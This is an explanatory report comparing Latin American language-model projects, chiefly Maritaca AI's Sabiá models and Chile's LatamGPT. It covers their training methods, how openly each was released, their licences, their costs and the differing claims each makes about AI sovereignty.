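# Maritaca AI and Other Latin American Language Model Projects Compared

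## The projects and what each set out to build

Maritaca AI is a Brazilian company that trains language models for Portuguese, called Sabiá, and sells access to them. LatamGPT is a free model for all of Latin America. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates the project with universities, libraries and public bodies in other countries. Several Brazilian universities and government agencies also run projects. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás counted more than 50 language models developed in Brazil, according to the business news site NeoFeed.

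Most of these projects respond to some mix of two complaints: that the region depends on AI from the United States and China, and that foreign models handle its languages, laws and habits badly. A company with paying customers and a publicly funded research centre have answered them in quite different ways.

### How a language model gets made

A large language model is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters has 70 billion of these numbers. Training sets them so that the formula predicts text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). For example, the Portuguese sentence "O Pix caiu na conta" means that a payment made through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, has reached the account. Given "O Pix caiu na", the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next.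 If the training text continues with "conta", the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make "conta" more likely next time. It repeats this process billions of times.

A network trained mostly on English web pages will have processed few sentences like that one. A Brazilian laboratory that wants to do better can train a model from scratch, which is very expensive, or take the weights of an existing model (the base model) and continue the same prediction training on a large amount of Portuguese text. The second option is called continued pre-training. It raises the probability of "conta", but the model still only continues text. If a user asks "Did my Pix arrive?", it may well produce another customer's question. Developers therefore add supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on example requests paired with good answers until it responds to requests.

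Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access through an API, which lets customers send text to the model. Others publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. In *Why Brazil needs to train its own AIs from scratch*, Nogueira calls a model open-source only if the developer also releases the training data and code, so that an outsider could rebuild it. News reports about LatamGPT often use "open-source" more loosely.

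### Maritaca AI

Rodrigo Nogueira, who wrote that essay, is Maritaca's founder and chief executive. According to *Rodrigo Frassetto Nogueira*, a profile by the São Paulo state research funder FAPESP, he earned his first two degrees at the State University of Campinas (Unicamp), where he is still a volunteer professor, and a doctorate at New York University in 2019, and he has worked at Google Research and Microsoft Research. BERTimbau, which predates Maritaca, is an open-source Portuguese version of Google's BERT, a language model that is small by today's standards. Nogueira lists BERTimbau first among the work he is best known for.

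The company's early models stayed close to that research tradition. *Sabiá-7B*, Maritaca AI's public description of a first-generation model, gives a small-scale example of continued pre-training. Maritaca took the weights of LLaMA-1-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and trained it further on Portuguese web pages. The training run covered 10 billion tokens from a collection of 7 billion, or about 1.4 passes through the data. Meta's licence allowed research use only, and Sabiá-7B inherited the restriction, so Maritaca could not build a business on it.

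Maritaca AI's *Contributing to AI research* dates the first Sabiá report to 2023, the Sabiá-2 and Sabiá-3 reports to 2024, and the Sabiá-4 report to 2026. According to Maritaca AI's *Blog da Maritaca*, the company released Sabiazinho-4, a small, fast model, on 5 January 2026 and Sabiá-4 on 19 January. By then its aim had narrowed from Portuguese in general to particular kinds of work. The launch post, Maritaca AI's *Sabiá-4*, lists what the company set out to improve, starting with Brazilian law and legal writing, followed by handling long documents such as case files and contracts, knowledge of Brazilian institutions and literature, and the ability to operate other software. Sabiá 4 Thinking, which works through a problem at length before answering, followed in the middle of the year. Maritaca AI's *Sabiá 4 Thinking* reports the largest gains in tasks with many steps, such as searching the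 web or completing a purchase. By November 2026, the newest model on the company's home page, Maritaca AI's *Intelligence that speaks your language*, was S5, priced at R$0.50 per million input tokens, compared with R$5.00 for Sabiá 4.

Maritaca's customers are developers and organisations that pay by the token, with a separate plan for companies that need a contract or guaranteed service. Its examples suggest it has in mind customers such as a clinic summarising a medical record, a law office extracting the claim and the amount in dispute from a complaint, or a government department sorting its incoming letters. Students, professors and researchers can apply for free credits. There is also a public chat site.

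Maritaca AI's *AI with Brazilian identity* states the company's purpose vaguely, promising AI that reflects "the unique knowledge of different regions of the world". The company's products give a clearer idea of the gap it aims to fill. Maritaca AI's *Meet Data Ocean* describes a service that connects Sabiá to dozens of Brazilian databases, including the central bank's interest rates, the census, court precedents and dengue alerts. The company argues that Brazil already produces good public statistics but scatters them across portals in formats that only specialists can use. When a user asks about dengue in Campinas, the model writes and runs the database queries and gives the source of each figure. Its local relevance therefore comes partly from looking up data, not only from training.

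### LatamGPT

Euronews (2026) describes CENIA as a private corporation with public funding. CENIA began work on LatamGPT in 2023. Mexico Business News' *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power* reported a June 2025 launch date and a target of matching ChatGPT 3.5, the version with which OpenAI launched its chatbot publicly in late 2022. The schedule slipped. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, presented the model on 10 February 2026, and the weights became available around 1 June.

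Despite its name, Latam-GPT is meant to spare others the cost of starting from scratch, not to compete with ChatGPT. CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, said at the launch that companies and public institutions would get the model free of charge to build their own applications, and mentioned hospitals with logistical problems, according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026). One Chilean firm, Digevo, planned to use it for customer service at airlines and shops, where callers use local slang. Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile told the agency that on its budget the model had "no chance" against the major ones. Nobody at CENIA seems to dispute this. Its chief executive, Rodrigo Durán, explained to La Nación why he does not seek to compete with other initiatives, as Bove (2026) reported in *Inteligencia artificial*. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) compares the model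 to public infrastructure, a shared base that one country might adapt to its legal documents and another to its health records, and mentions that Chilean municipalities were already testing it to reduce school dropout.

Published descriptions disagree on the basic facts. Brookings, writing in November 2025, gave the size as around 50 billion parameters. At the launch bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* gave 70 billion and named Meta's Llama 3.1 as the base. The later figure is almost certainly right for the model that CENIA released. Continued pre-training normally leaves the number of weights as it was, and Meta published Llama 3.1 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion, so a 50-billion model would have no obvious parent. The lower number probably survives from an earlier design. (A third version, the "70000 parameters" in Access Partnership's *Launch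 of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America*, looks like a slip in translating the Spanish "70.000 millones".)

The number of partners has grown, and sources have also counted them differently. Brookings reported more than 30 institutions before the launch, and bne IntelliNews reported more than 60 in eight countries at the launch. The latest figures, released with CENIA's October 2026 agreement with Microsoft, are about 60 institutions from 15 countries and more than 300 billion tokens of Spanish and Portuguese text, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). The earlier count of eight countries may have been incomplete, since AFP's launch report named eight after the word "including", while bne IntelliNews, which cites AFP, gave eight as the total. Mexico Business News had earlier listed the United States and Spain among the supporters,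 so the total also depends on whether partners outside Latin America are counted.

CENIA describes the gap in terms of training data. According to TeleSemana, the project's promoters say that Spanish makes up about 4% of the large models' training text and Portuguese about 2%. AFP illustrates the result with ChatGPT's picture of a typical Chilean man, who wears a poncho in front of the Andes. Brookings wrote of the Indigenous languages Quechua, Guaraní and Mapudungun as if they were already in the project's training text, but at the launch the developers still spoke of adding such languages later. CENIA's general manager told Brookings that representing the region's full diversity would probably take at least a decade.

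### Brazil's public and academic projects

SoberanIA is a project of the state government of Piauí, in Brazil's poor north-east. Its name combines *soberania* (sovereignty) and *IA*, the Portuguese abbreviation for AI. The state wants a platform "100% in Portuguese" for health, education and public security, according to IIA-LNCC, the AI institute of the federal laboratory for scientific computing. Staff from the institute and two federal ministries visited in April 2025 to look for ways to cooperate, including access to the Santos Dumont supercomputer.

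The Federal University of Goiás is behind two small models, GAIA and Lumi. Its AI centre, CEIA, developed GAIA with the Brazilian AI association ABRIA and the companies Nama and Amadeus AI. Google DeepMind's *Introducing GAIA, a Brazilian Portuguese Gemma 3 model* describes how they took Gemma 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Google, and trained it further on Portuguese. The university presented Lumi in November 2026. Del Carmen (2026) reported in *Universidade brasileira lança IA para reduzir dependência estrangeira* that Lumi also has four billion parameters and that companies can adapt it with their own data. Models of this size can run on a single good graphics card, so a firm can use them without sending its documents to anyone else.

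Serpro, the state-owned company that does much of the federal government's computing, has its own sovereign AI platform. Others also want it as a customer. Nogueira proposes a public competition to train Brazilian models, in which the two best teams would get priority to supply Serpro and other federal bodies.

### What each project means by "sovereign"

Brookings defines sovereign AI as "the capacity of a country or region to control its AI systems". The definition doesn't specify which part of the system the country or region must control, and the projects differ on this.

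Maritaca uses the word "sovereignty" in two senses that are easy to confuse, the first of which refers to a product feature. Customers who add "br-sp" to the model's name pay 30% more to have their requests processed in São Paulo, so that nothing in them leaves the country. Maritaca AI's *Inference 100% in Brazil* presents this as an answer to "data sovereignty and residency requirements", such as those that Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, sets for sensitive personal data. A hospital that pays the extra knows where its patients' records go, but it has no more say over the model than any other customer.

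In his essay, Nogueira sets a higher standard, that Brazil should be able to train such models from scratch. São Paulo's state court already drafts case summaries with a tool that runs on OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and the federal audit court's assistant also runs on foreign models. He argues that a foreign leader could threaten to switch them off at the first political dispute, and that Brazilian alternatives would give the country "far more cards to play" even if they were somewhat worse. Nogueira has an interest in the proposal, since Maritaca would be a candidate for the public money he wants spent. His own products also fall short of this standard, since he writes that Maritaca specialises in adapting open-weight models, and the first Sabiá began as Meta's LLaMA.

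For LatamGPT, sovereignty has more to do with taking part. Boric said that the model made the region "an active and sovereign player in the economy of the future", and added, "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu." Access Partnership, summarizing the launch, wrote of "technological and cultural sovereignty". Soto says in Marca Chile (2026), the country's promotion site, that Latin America can join the AI revolution "as an active participant". None of this requires independence from foreign suppliers, and the project has not had it. Yet its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, calls Latam-GPT "the first foundation model created completely within Latin America". That claim is hard to reconcile with the model's Llama base, which Meta had trained before CENIA added anything.

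A ministry that has downloaded LatamGPT's weights can keep running them on its own machines whatever happens in Washington or Santiago, while an API customer of Maritaca cannot. The ministry has no such assurance about the next version. Nogueira names Llama among the model families whose owners no longer publish their best work openly, and he expects developers to stop releasing strong open-weight models. If he is right, projects that build on other people's weights will be affected, and so will Maritaca.

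The Brazilian public and academic projects make smaller or different claims about sovereignty. In Piauí, it means a platform in the national language, controlled by the state that uses it. Lumi's stated purpose is only to reduce dependence on foreign AI. Patricia Magalhães, who heads NeuralMind, an older company with roots in Unicamp's laboratories, says similarly in NeoFeed, "We cannot be 100% dependent on external AIs." For Serpro, sovereignty most naturally refers to the operator, a state company running AI for the state. Nogueira makes the same case for government in general, writing that it needs "sovereignty over the models that process sensitive citizen data". Google DeepMind instead argues for GAIA on quality, because general-purpose models can translate Brazilian Portuguese less accurately and miss the context of a conversation. A better model on an American base can address those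 problems.

| Project | Type of organisation | Languages | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritaca AI (Sabiá) | Private company | Portuguese, with a Brazilian focus | Developers, companies and public bodies that pay for access |
| LatamGPT | Regional partnership under CENIA, a private corporation with public funding | Spanish and Portuguese; Indigenous languages planned | Developers, governments, universities and companies |
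| SoberanIA | State government of Piauí, with federal partners | Portuguese | Public services in health, education and security |
| GAIA | University centre, industry association and two companies | Portuguese | Developers of Portuguese-language applications |
| Lumi | Federal University of Goiás | Portuguese | Companies that adapt it with their own data |
| Serpro's platform | Federal state-owned company | Portuguese | Government bodies |

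## How the models were trained and what was released

Maritaca and CENIA built Sabiá-4 and LatamGPT, respectively, by adapting other developers' models through continued pre-training and fine-tuning. The two projects used fairly similar training methods but differ much more in what outsiders can check, download and change.

### Sabiá-4's four stages

*Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages of training. Seven of the nine authors work at Maritaca and two at Jusbrasil, a Brazilian legal information company, which fits the model's emphasis on law.

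The first stage is continued pre-training on general Portuguese text and Brazilian legal documents. Maritaca's software filters the documents for quality, scores them for relevance and rewrites text so that the model can learn more from it. A court ruling, for instance, may have only two useful paragraphs among case numbers and stock phrases. According to the paper, including legal text at this stage is essential for good results on legal tasks later.

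The second stage lengthens the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Maritaca AI's first-generation Sabiá-7B could handle 2,048 tokens, a few pages. Sabiá-4 handles 128,000, roughly a 250-page book, so a lawyer can submit a large part of a case file in one go. To get there, Maritaca trained the model on documents that are long to begin with. (The newer S5 takes a million tokens.)

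The third stage is supervised fine-tuning on examples of chat, code, legal work and function calling. In function calling, the model writes a structured request that another program carries out, such as an instruction to a bank's software to send a Pix payment. Maritaca generated many of these examples artificially. It also added more long conversations, because earlier Sabiá models got worse as a dialogue went on.

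The last stage, preference alignment, typically trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, making the answer marked as better more likely. Maritaca used this stage to improve writing style and attention to small details in a request. Laitz and colleagues do not name the algorithm or say who judged the answers.

Nogueira writes in *Scaling LLM training at Maritaca AI* that the company bases its goals on customer complaints and comparisons with rival models. It then runs hundreds of small experiments to decide what goes into the final, expensive training run.

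Laitz and colleagues describe the starting model only as "a general-purpose base model" and give no parameter count or corpus size. Maritaca disclosed more for the earlier Sabiá-7B, naming the base model (LLaMA-1-7B) and the web collection (ClueWeb22) and giving the number of tokens.

The missing name matters most for the argument about sovereignty, because a buyer who shares Nogueira's worry about foreign control cannot find out whether Sabiá-4 was built on an American or a Chinese model. Outsiders also cannot compare Sabiá-4 with its base to measure what Maritaca's own training added, or see any conditions that the base model's licence puts on Maritaca. Meta's recent licences require developers to put "Llama" at the front of the name of any model they make with it, so the name Sabiá-4 is slight evidence that the base is not a Llama model. Maritaca has an obvious commercial reason not to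 name the base, since a competitor could then build on the same model.

Even less information may be available about the newest generation. Maritaca AI's *Meet S5* refers readers to technical reports for earlier models, but only to a launch post for S5.

### LatamGPT's recipe

CENIA names Llama 3.1 70B as LatamGPT's base in the model card, the description that developers publish with a model's weights. The copy of the card that the Hugging Face user StudioRose95 posted lists about 297 billion tokens of further training, with data from 20 countries.

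Disclosure like this makes research easier. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, gives LatamGPT's base model and token count in one sentence. The study could only describe PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, as "supposedly" having a certain design.

Omar Florez, who leads the project's pre-training, explained the choice of data in *Latam GPT* (2026), his slides for a conference in Lima. In any large collection of text, a few words appear constantly and most rarely, a pattern linguists call Zipf's law. Latin American names and dialect words are among the rare ones in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and a model learns little about a word that appears only a handful of times in its training data. CENIA therefore looked for text in universities, national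 libraries and congresses, much of which web crawlers had never collected. Its plan also included artificially generated text.

The 20 countries include Argentina, Cuba, Puerto Rico and Venezuela. The card uses the phrase "Latin America and the Caribbean", but the list leaves out Haiti, Jamaica and the rest of the non-Spanish-speaking Caribbean.

The continued pre-training had two phases. The first used a general blend of 240 billion tokens. The second used 60 billion tokens of higher-quality text and question-and-answer material, which is closer to the way people use a chatbot. Developers often use their best text at the end of training, when updates to the weights are getting smaller.

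The learning rate, which sets the size of those changes, is hard to get right. Larger changes teach the model more about Latin America but overwrite more of what it learned in Meta's original training. Florez's team tried several rates and mixed science and mathematics text back in to help the model retain that earlier training, but the finished model still lost some general ability.

Florez's figures also show why CENIA did not start from nothing. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic in a training run as six operations per parameter per token:

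6 × 70 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 1.26 × 10²³ operations

The alternative in the slides, training a model of the same size from scratch on two trillion tokens, would take 8.4 × 10²³ operations, nearly seven times as many as the shorter run. Two trillion tokens is still far fewer than the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Florez estimated that the shorter run would take six days on 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips. That looks optimistic, because each chip would have to perform about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly double an H200's rated speed at the 16-bit precision common in training.

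Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed, for conversation and other tasks in Spanish, Portuguese and English. The slides list one more stage, direct preference optimization, a form of the preference alignment that Sabiá-4 received. The model card doesn't mention this stage, and the released model's name, Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0, refers only to SFT. CENIA probably left preference training for a later version.

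Featherless, which hosts LatamGPT, lists the model's context window as 32,768 tokens (*Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0*, 2026), about a quarter of Sabiá-4's. Llama 3.1 itself accepts 128,000, so either CENIA's training shortened the window or Featherless set its own limit.

### Was LatamGPT "built entirely in the region"?

Latam-GPT's own page describes a model "built entirely in the region", from data collection to final refinement. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Vladimir Araujo, a language-model researcher who knows some of the people on the project and admires its ambition, accepts this for the work that CENIA and its partners did, but not for the weights. SpaceDaily reported that CENIA developed a first version on Amazon's cloud, so even the work done in the region relied on foreign infrastructure.

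CENIA added about 300 billion tokens to Meta's 15 trillion, so roughly 98% of the training text came before CENIA's work. That share somewhat understates CENIA's influence, because text used late in training tends to affect a model more than its share suggests, but "entirely" is still inaccurate.

The claim to be the first such model is also questionable. LatamGPT wasn't trained from scratch, so it counts as a model created in Latin America only if continued pre-training of a foreign model counts, and Maritaca did that with LLaMA in 2023. CENIA can fairly claim the first openly downloadable model of this size with data from across the region. The page was online by January 2025, more than a year before the weights were released, so its wording may reflect an earlier plan.

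### Openness, item by item

| Item | Sabiá-4 | LatamGPT 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not released | Downloadable since about 1 June 2026 |
| Base model | Not named | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Training data | Not released | Promised; no release confirmed |
| Training code | Not released | Promised; no release confirmed |
| Training report | Published in February 2026, without the base, size or token count | Promised; no release confirmed |
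| Benchmarks (standard tests) | Some public, some internal | At least one large test public |
| Licence | Paid service on Maritaca's terms | Meta's Llama 3.1 licence |
| Commercial use | Yes, through the API | Yes, within Meta's terms |

LatamGPT is clearly more open than Sabiá-4, because anyone can download, study and change its weights. Sabiá-4 is better documented for now. According to the LatamGPT model card, a data catalogue and a technical report were due "soon", and the corpus would appear on Hugging Face. The code was also to be released, according to Florez's slides. There was no sign of the corpus or the report by early December 2026. In late July, LatamGPT's models page on Hugging Face listed the 70-billion-parameter model and one small companion, a tool for estimating how predictable a text is. Until the corpus is released, nobody outside the project can check how much of the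 text came from each country or how much was machine-generated.

Maritaca published many test scores for a model that outsiders can use but not download, while CENIA published weights with no scores. The omission troubled Araujo enough that he ran the tests himself, which he could do because the weights were public. One of his tests was CHOCLO, CENIA's own set of questions about Latin American culture, which is free to download. Araujo counted 104,847 questions in it.

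Maritaca has become more open about its tests. In February, Laitz and colleagues wrote that three of the benchmarks would be "published soon". Maritaca AI now reports S5's results on twelve public benchmarks, with code for repeating them. These include two of the three, a test based on exams for judges and a test of web research. The third, on federal law, is not among the twelve, and it was the one on which Sabiá-4 did best against foreign rivals. Several of the tests that Maritaca AI used for Sabiá 4 Thinking are also marked "Internal".

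### Why the Llama licence isn't open source

In *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, published on a European Commission site about open-source software, Linna (2026) used the common label "open source" for the model. The label is wrong by the usual definition, which is maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative (OSI) and requires a licence to let anyone use the work for any purpose. For AI, the OSI also asks for the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a comparable system.

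Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024) doesn't meet the first condition. It allows free commercial use, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out needs separate permission. The accompanying use policy forbids whole fields of activity, including military work and the operation of critical infrastructure. Few Latin American firms will ever reach the user limit, but the forbidden uses are more of a problem for governments. A state electricity company that wanted LatamGPT to help run its grid would have to check whether Meta's policy allows it, even though the model came from a Chilean research centre.

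The conditions also apply to anyone who builds on LatamGPT. Those who distribute an adapted version must display "Built with Llama", put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name and include a copy of the agreement. If they break the terms, Meta can end their licence and require them to stop using the model, though it can't remotely disable their copies. Disputes go to courts in California.

*Llama 3.1*, an entry in the European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on openness, found that Meta had not disclosed its training data and had released code only for running the model. If CENIA releases its own corpus and code, others will be able to repeat its continued pre-training of Llama 3.1, but Meta's much larger share of the training will stay closed.

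Future versions could be released under different terms. TeleSemana pointed out that CENIA's October agreement with Microsoft doesn't specify the licence or how others will get the model.

### GAIA, Lumi and Biatron

Like the larger LatamGPT, GAIA, from the Federal University of Goiás and its partners, has downloadable weights adapted from an existing model, in this case Google's Gemma 3. Google's terms for Gemma 3 allow commercial use but prohibit certain uses, and anyone who adapts the model must pass those restrictions on. Such restrictions are common among Portuguese-language models. For example, a catalogue by the University of São Paulo (USP) lists Aira 2, which builds on the foreign model BLOOM and has a RAIL licence that also limits how people may use it.

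The base model and licence of Lumi, the same university's newer four-billion-parameter model, are unconfirmed. A company should confirm both before building a product on it. If the weights came from Gemma 3 or Llama, Google's or Meta's licence terms would still apply, whatever the university permits.

Biatron, an academic model for Portuguese, has the most complete release. Its developers have published the final weights, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can use these to trace when the model gained or lost an ability, which they can't do with Sabiá-4 or LatamGPT. But Biatron has only about 350 million parameters, 1/200 as many as LatamGPT, and its developers had no comparable commercial product to protect.

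### What a hospital could do with each

Suppose a hospital in Recife wants software to turn doctors' notes into discharge summaries, and its rules require the notes to stay on its own machines.

The hospital cannot install Maritaca AI's current models under the company's standard terms, which offer neither weights for download nor a licence to run the models on a customer's premises. *Sabiá-2* (Almeida, Abonizio and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier generation of models that Maritaca AI also offered in an encrypted form, called MariTalk Local, for customers to run themselves. AWS Marketplace offers *Sabiá-2 Small (preview)*, another model of that generation, for deployment on Amazon's cloud. Maritaca AI's *Privacy Policy* still mentions "on-premise distributions of Sabiá models", but this probably refers to the earlier models, since the company explicitly says that it does not offer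 the current ones this way. The hospital could ask for a special contract, though nothing in the published business plan suggests that it would include installation.

If the rule were only that notes must stay in Brazil, Maritaca would become an option. The hospital could use S5 and pay the 30% surcharge for processing in São Paulo. Maritaca discards the text of requests and answers once it has replied and doesn't train on them. Error logs are an exception to check with a lawyer, because they may contain fragments of a request and Maritaca keeps them for up to thirty days. The hospital couldn't fine-tune the model on its own summaries. Maritaca recommends retrieval instead, in which software looks up relevant documents, such as the hospital's template, and adds them to each request.

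LatamGPT satisfies the strict rule but needs a lot of hardware. Each of its 70 billion parameters takes two bytes at the usual precision, so the weights alone need about 140 GB of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), and the notes being processed need more. The hospital would need at least two 80 GB cards, and preferably more. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the memory needed for the weights, usually with a small loss of quality. The hospital can fine-tune the model on its own summaries, disconnect the server from the internet and keep the same version for years, but it is also responsible for all security and testing. The model card warns against using LatamGPT in health care without additional controls and recommends that experts review its answers, so a doctor would still have to read every summary.

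GAIA needs about 8 GB for its weights and would fit on the graphics card of a good office workstation. The hospital could try it in an afternoon, but a model this small will probably make more mistakes with long or complicated notes. Lumi would need about the same memory, but the hospital could run it locally only if its licence and the form of its release allow that. Biatron would run on a laptop, but it is a research model and is not suitable for discharge summaries.

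However, the hospital doesn't need a Latin American model to keep its notes on site. It could download Llama 3.1 itself, or a newer and smaller open-weight model such as Gemma 4 31B or Qwen3.6 27B, and have the same control over its data. LatamGPT would be worth choosing only if it summarized that hospital's notes better than these models do.

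## Who pays, who decides and who is accountable

A small company or research centre can afford to adapt an existing model, but training a frontier model from scratch costs hundreds of times more. Maritaca and CENIA have both kept to adapting existing models, and even for that they rent their computers from American companies.

### LatamGPT's budget

LatamGPT began with about $550,000. *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) reports that about $300,000 came from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Amazon added cloud support. Rivero also counts more than 200 collaborators, so their own institutions must have paid most of them.

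The continued pre-training is the one large expense with a published price. Florez put it at $360,000 for the 1.26 × 10²³ operations worked out earlier. That price holds up much better than the six-day schedule that goes with it. Six days on 128 H200 chips matches the top 16-bit speed on Nvidia's data sheet, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. Ordinary training doesn't meet that condition, and it also loses time moving data between chips. Nogueira gives 40% of the normal rated speed as typical of well-run training, which leads to:

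1.26 × 10²³ operations ÷ (0.4 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds ≈ 88,000 chip-hours

At that rate the run would take about 29 days on 128 chips or about two weeks on 256 (the slides mention both numbers), so the six-day schedule isn't believable. The $360,000 price is believable, since over 88,000 hours it comes to roughly $4.10 an hour, close to the $4.40 that Nogueira quotes for a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, from a specialised cloud company. If the run had taken six days, CENIA would have been paying almost $20 an hour.

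If all $360,000 came out of the starting budget, CENIA had $190,000 left for fine-tuning, failed attempts, data collection and tests. That is very tight by Maritaca's standards. Nogueira estimates that the final, largest training runs take only about a fifth of the computing budget for a new generation of models. At that ratio, CENIA would have needed around $1.7 million. Either it ran far fewer experiments or Amazon's support covered much of the bill. The second explanation is plausible because, by Nogueira's figures, the big cloud providers charge nearly three times as much as the specialised ones, which would bring the single run close to $1 million.

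### What Maritaca spends and earns

A generation of Maritaca's models costs more, mainly because of experiments. Nogueira budgets for about 500 training runs on small models, ten on medium-sized ones and one or two on the largest, which have around a trillion parameters. Computing costs total about $1.4 million, excluding salaries. He based this figure on the price of renting Nvidia chips, although Maritaca does most of this training on Google's chips.

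His example of a large run uses a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active for each token. Training it on 500 billion tokens takes 1.47 × 10²³ operations, only slightly more than LatamGPT's run, even though the model is more than twenty times as large.

| Training | New text | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LatamGPT, continued pre-training, one run | 300 billion tokens | $360,000 |
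| Nogueira's mixture-of-experts example, one run | 500 billion tokens | About $200,000 from a specialised cloud company, $550,000 from a large one |
| Maritaca, computing for a whole generation | Hundreds of runs | About $1.4 million |
| Nogueira's general range for continued pre-training | 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens | $1 million to $10 million |
| Nogueira's range for a frontier model from scratch | 10 to 30 trillion tokens | $100 million to over $1 billion |

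The general range for continued pre-training comes from Nogueira's essay on Brazil's need for its own models. Its low end is well above the cost of either single run in the table, and he doesn't explain the difference. The range may allow for failed runs, or for models that use all their parameters on every token. The higher figures are the safer assumption when budgeting for a project like LatamGPT, since a first attempt seldom works.

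Maritaca has to recover its costs from customers. At Nogueira's exchange rate of R$5 to the dollar, $1.4 million is R$7 million. S5 costs R$0.50 per million input tokens, so customers would have to send 14 trillion tokens to cover that sum through input charges alone. Maritaca AI equates a million tokens with about 700 pages of Portuguese, so this would be nearly ten billion pages. Charges for output and for the more expensive Sabiá 4 considerably reduce the volume needed, but the company must also pay for the machines that answer requests. A few large customers would make a great difference, and the largest one available is the Brazilian state.

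The company's owners are harder to identify. Maritaca AI names no shareholders or investors in its description of itself. Nogueira writes that Maritaca has "already invested millions" in its training methods, but does not say where the money came from. A ministry considering a long contract would want to know who owns the company, because a new owner could raise prices, drop a model or sell the company abroad.

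### Renting from Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Maritaca does most of its pre-training and supervised fine-tuning on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which it rents through Google's cloud. Nogueira says they are harder to use than Nvidia's chips and tend to cost more for the same computation. He prefers them because Google lets customers start a large cluster on demand and charges by the second, so the engineers can shut everything down and stop paying when an experiment fails. By default, Maritaca pre-trains on machines that cost half the usual price but that Google can take back at any moment, so it saves the training state every 30 to 60 minutes.

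This arrangement is sensible for a small company, but it means that a foreign cut-off like the one Nogueira fears for Brazil's courts could stop Maritaca from training its next model. The company could switch to rented Nvidia chips with some delay, but those chips are also American.

CENIA developed a first version of LatamGPT on Amazon's cloud, and by October 2026 the model was running on Microsoft's Azure, according to TeleSemana (2026). That month CENIA and Microsoft signed a two-year memorandum. Its first phase gives CENIA $250,000 in Azure credits, to use by February 2027, and technical help from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. The credits pay for computing, not salaries. At the $12 an hour that Nogueira quotes for a B200 from a large provider, they would run one eight-chip server for about three and a half months. Repeating the continued pre-training at that price would cost around $470,000,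 so the credits can keep the existing model online and pay for small experiments, but a second LatamGPT of the same size would need more money.

Chile does have an alternative. The University of Tarapacá, in the northern city of Arica, has invested in a supercomputing centre that Rivero calls the first in Latin America able to train large models domestically. Rivero gives the cost as $10 million, while other reports put it as low as $4.5 million. The higher figure may include the building and power supply, and the lower one only the machines. Rivero does not say that the centre trained any version of LatamGPT, and the move to Azure suggests that CENIA was not relying on it in late 2026. At either price, the centre cost as much as a dozen or more training runs like LatamGPT's, so it makes sense only if many other projects use it.

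### A company, a coordinating centre and a change of president

Maritaca's management decides what a new Sabiá model should learn. Nogueira says it considers coverage of the Brazilian market, the return for existing customers, technical feasibility and advantage over rivals. This process favors lawyers but probably not Guarani speakers, because few of them are large customers.

CENIA can choose goals that no customer would pay for. Rivero thinks preserving Indigenous languages is one use that global platforms would probably never take up. But CENIA has to persuade governments and partners to keep contributing. Rivero and Brookings describe the partners as sources of data, people and local uses, and neither mentions them having a vote on what goes into the model or when CENIA releases it. A library in Lima that dislikes how CENIA uses its records seems to have no real option except to stop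 sending them.

Boric presented LatamGPT on 10 February 2026, and José Antonio Kast, from the opposing side of Chilean politics, succeeded him as president on 11 March. The change of government put the project at risk, but it continued. CENIA released the weights around the start of June, Rodrigo Durán was still speaking for it as chief executive when Bove reported on him in July, and the Microsoft agreement followed in October. These events do not show whether the new government has kept CENIA's public funding at its earlier level. CENIA may well be short of money, given that it accepted $250,000 in credits, most of them for a single summer.

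### What the critics say about LatamGPT

Rivero worries most that governments will lose interest. He cites as a precedent a fibre-optic network that UNASUR, a union of South American states, announced in 2009 to reduce the region's dependence on internet routes through the United States. Nobody built it, and UNASUR had collapsed by 2019. The comparison is useful for future versions of LatamGPT but rather unfair to version 1.0, because its weights will keep working even if every partner leaves.

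He also argues that OpenAI or Google could adapt their own models to the region at trivial cost, so LatamGPT's advantage might not last. Florez's figures support this, since a company spending billions can easily afford a job that CENIA could do for $360,000. CENIA does have uncrawled regional text that those companies may lack, but once it publishes the corpus, as it has promised, they can train on it too.

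Whether that would count as failure depends on LatamGPT's purpose. Publishing the data would be a mistake if the aim is to win users, but if the aim is to make AI work better for Latin Americans, a future ChatGPT that had learned from Peruvian library records would be a success, though the region would remain as dependent as before. Durán says he does not want to compete with other initiatives, which fits the second aim, but the talk of sovereignty at the launch doesn't fit it very well.

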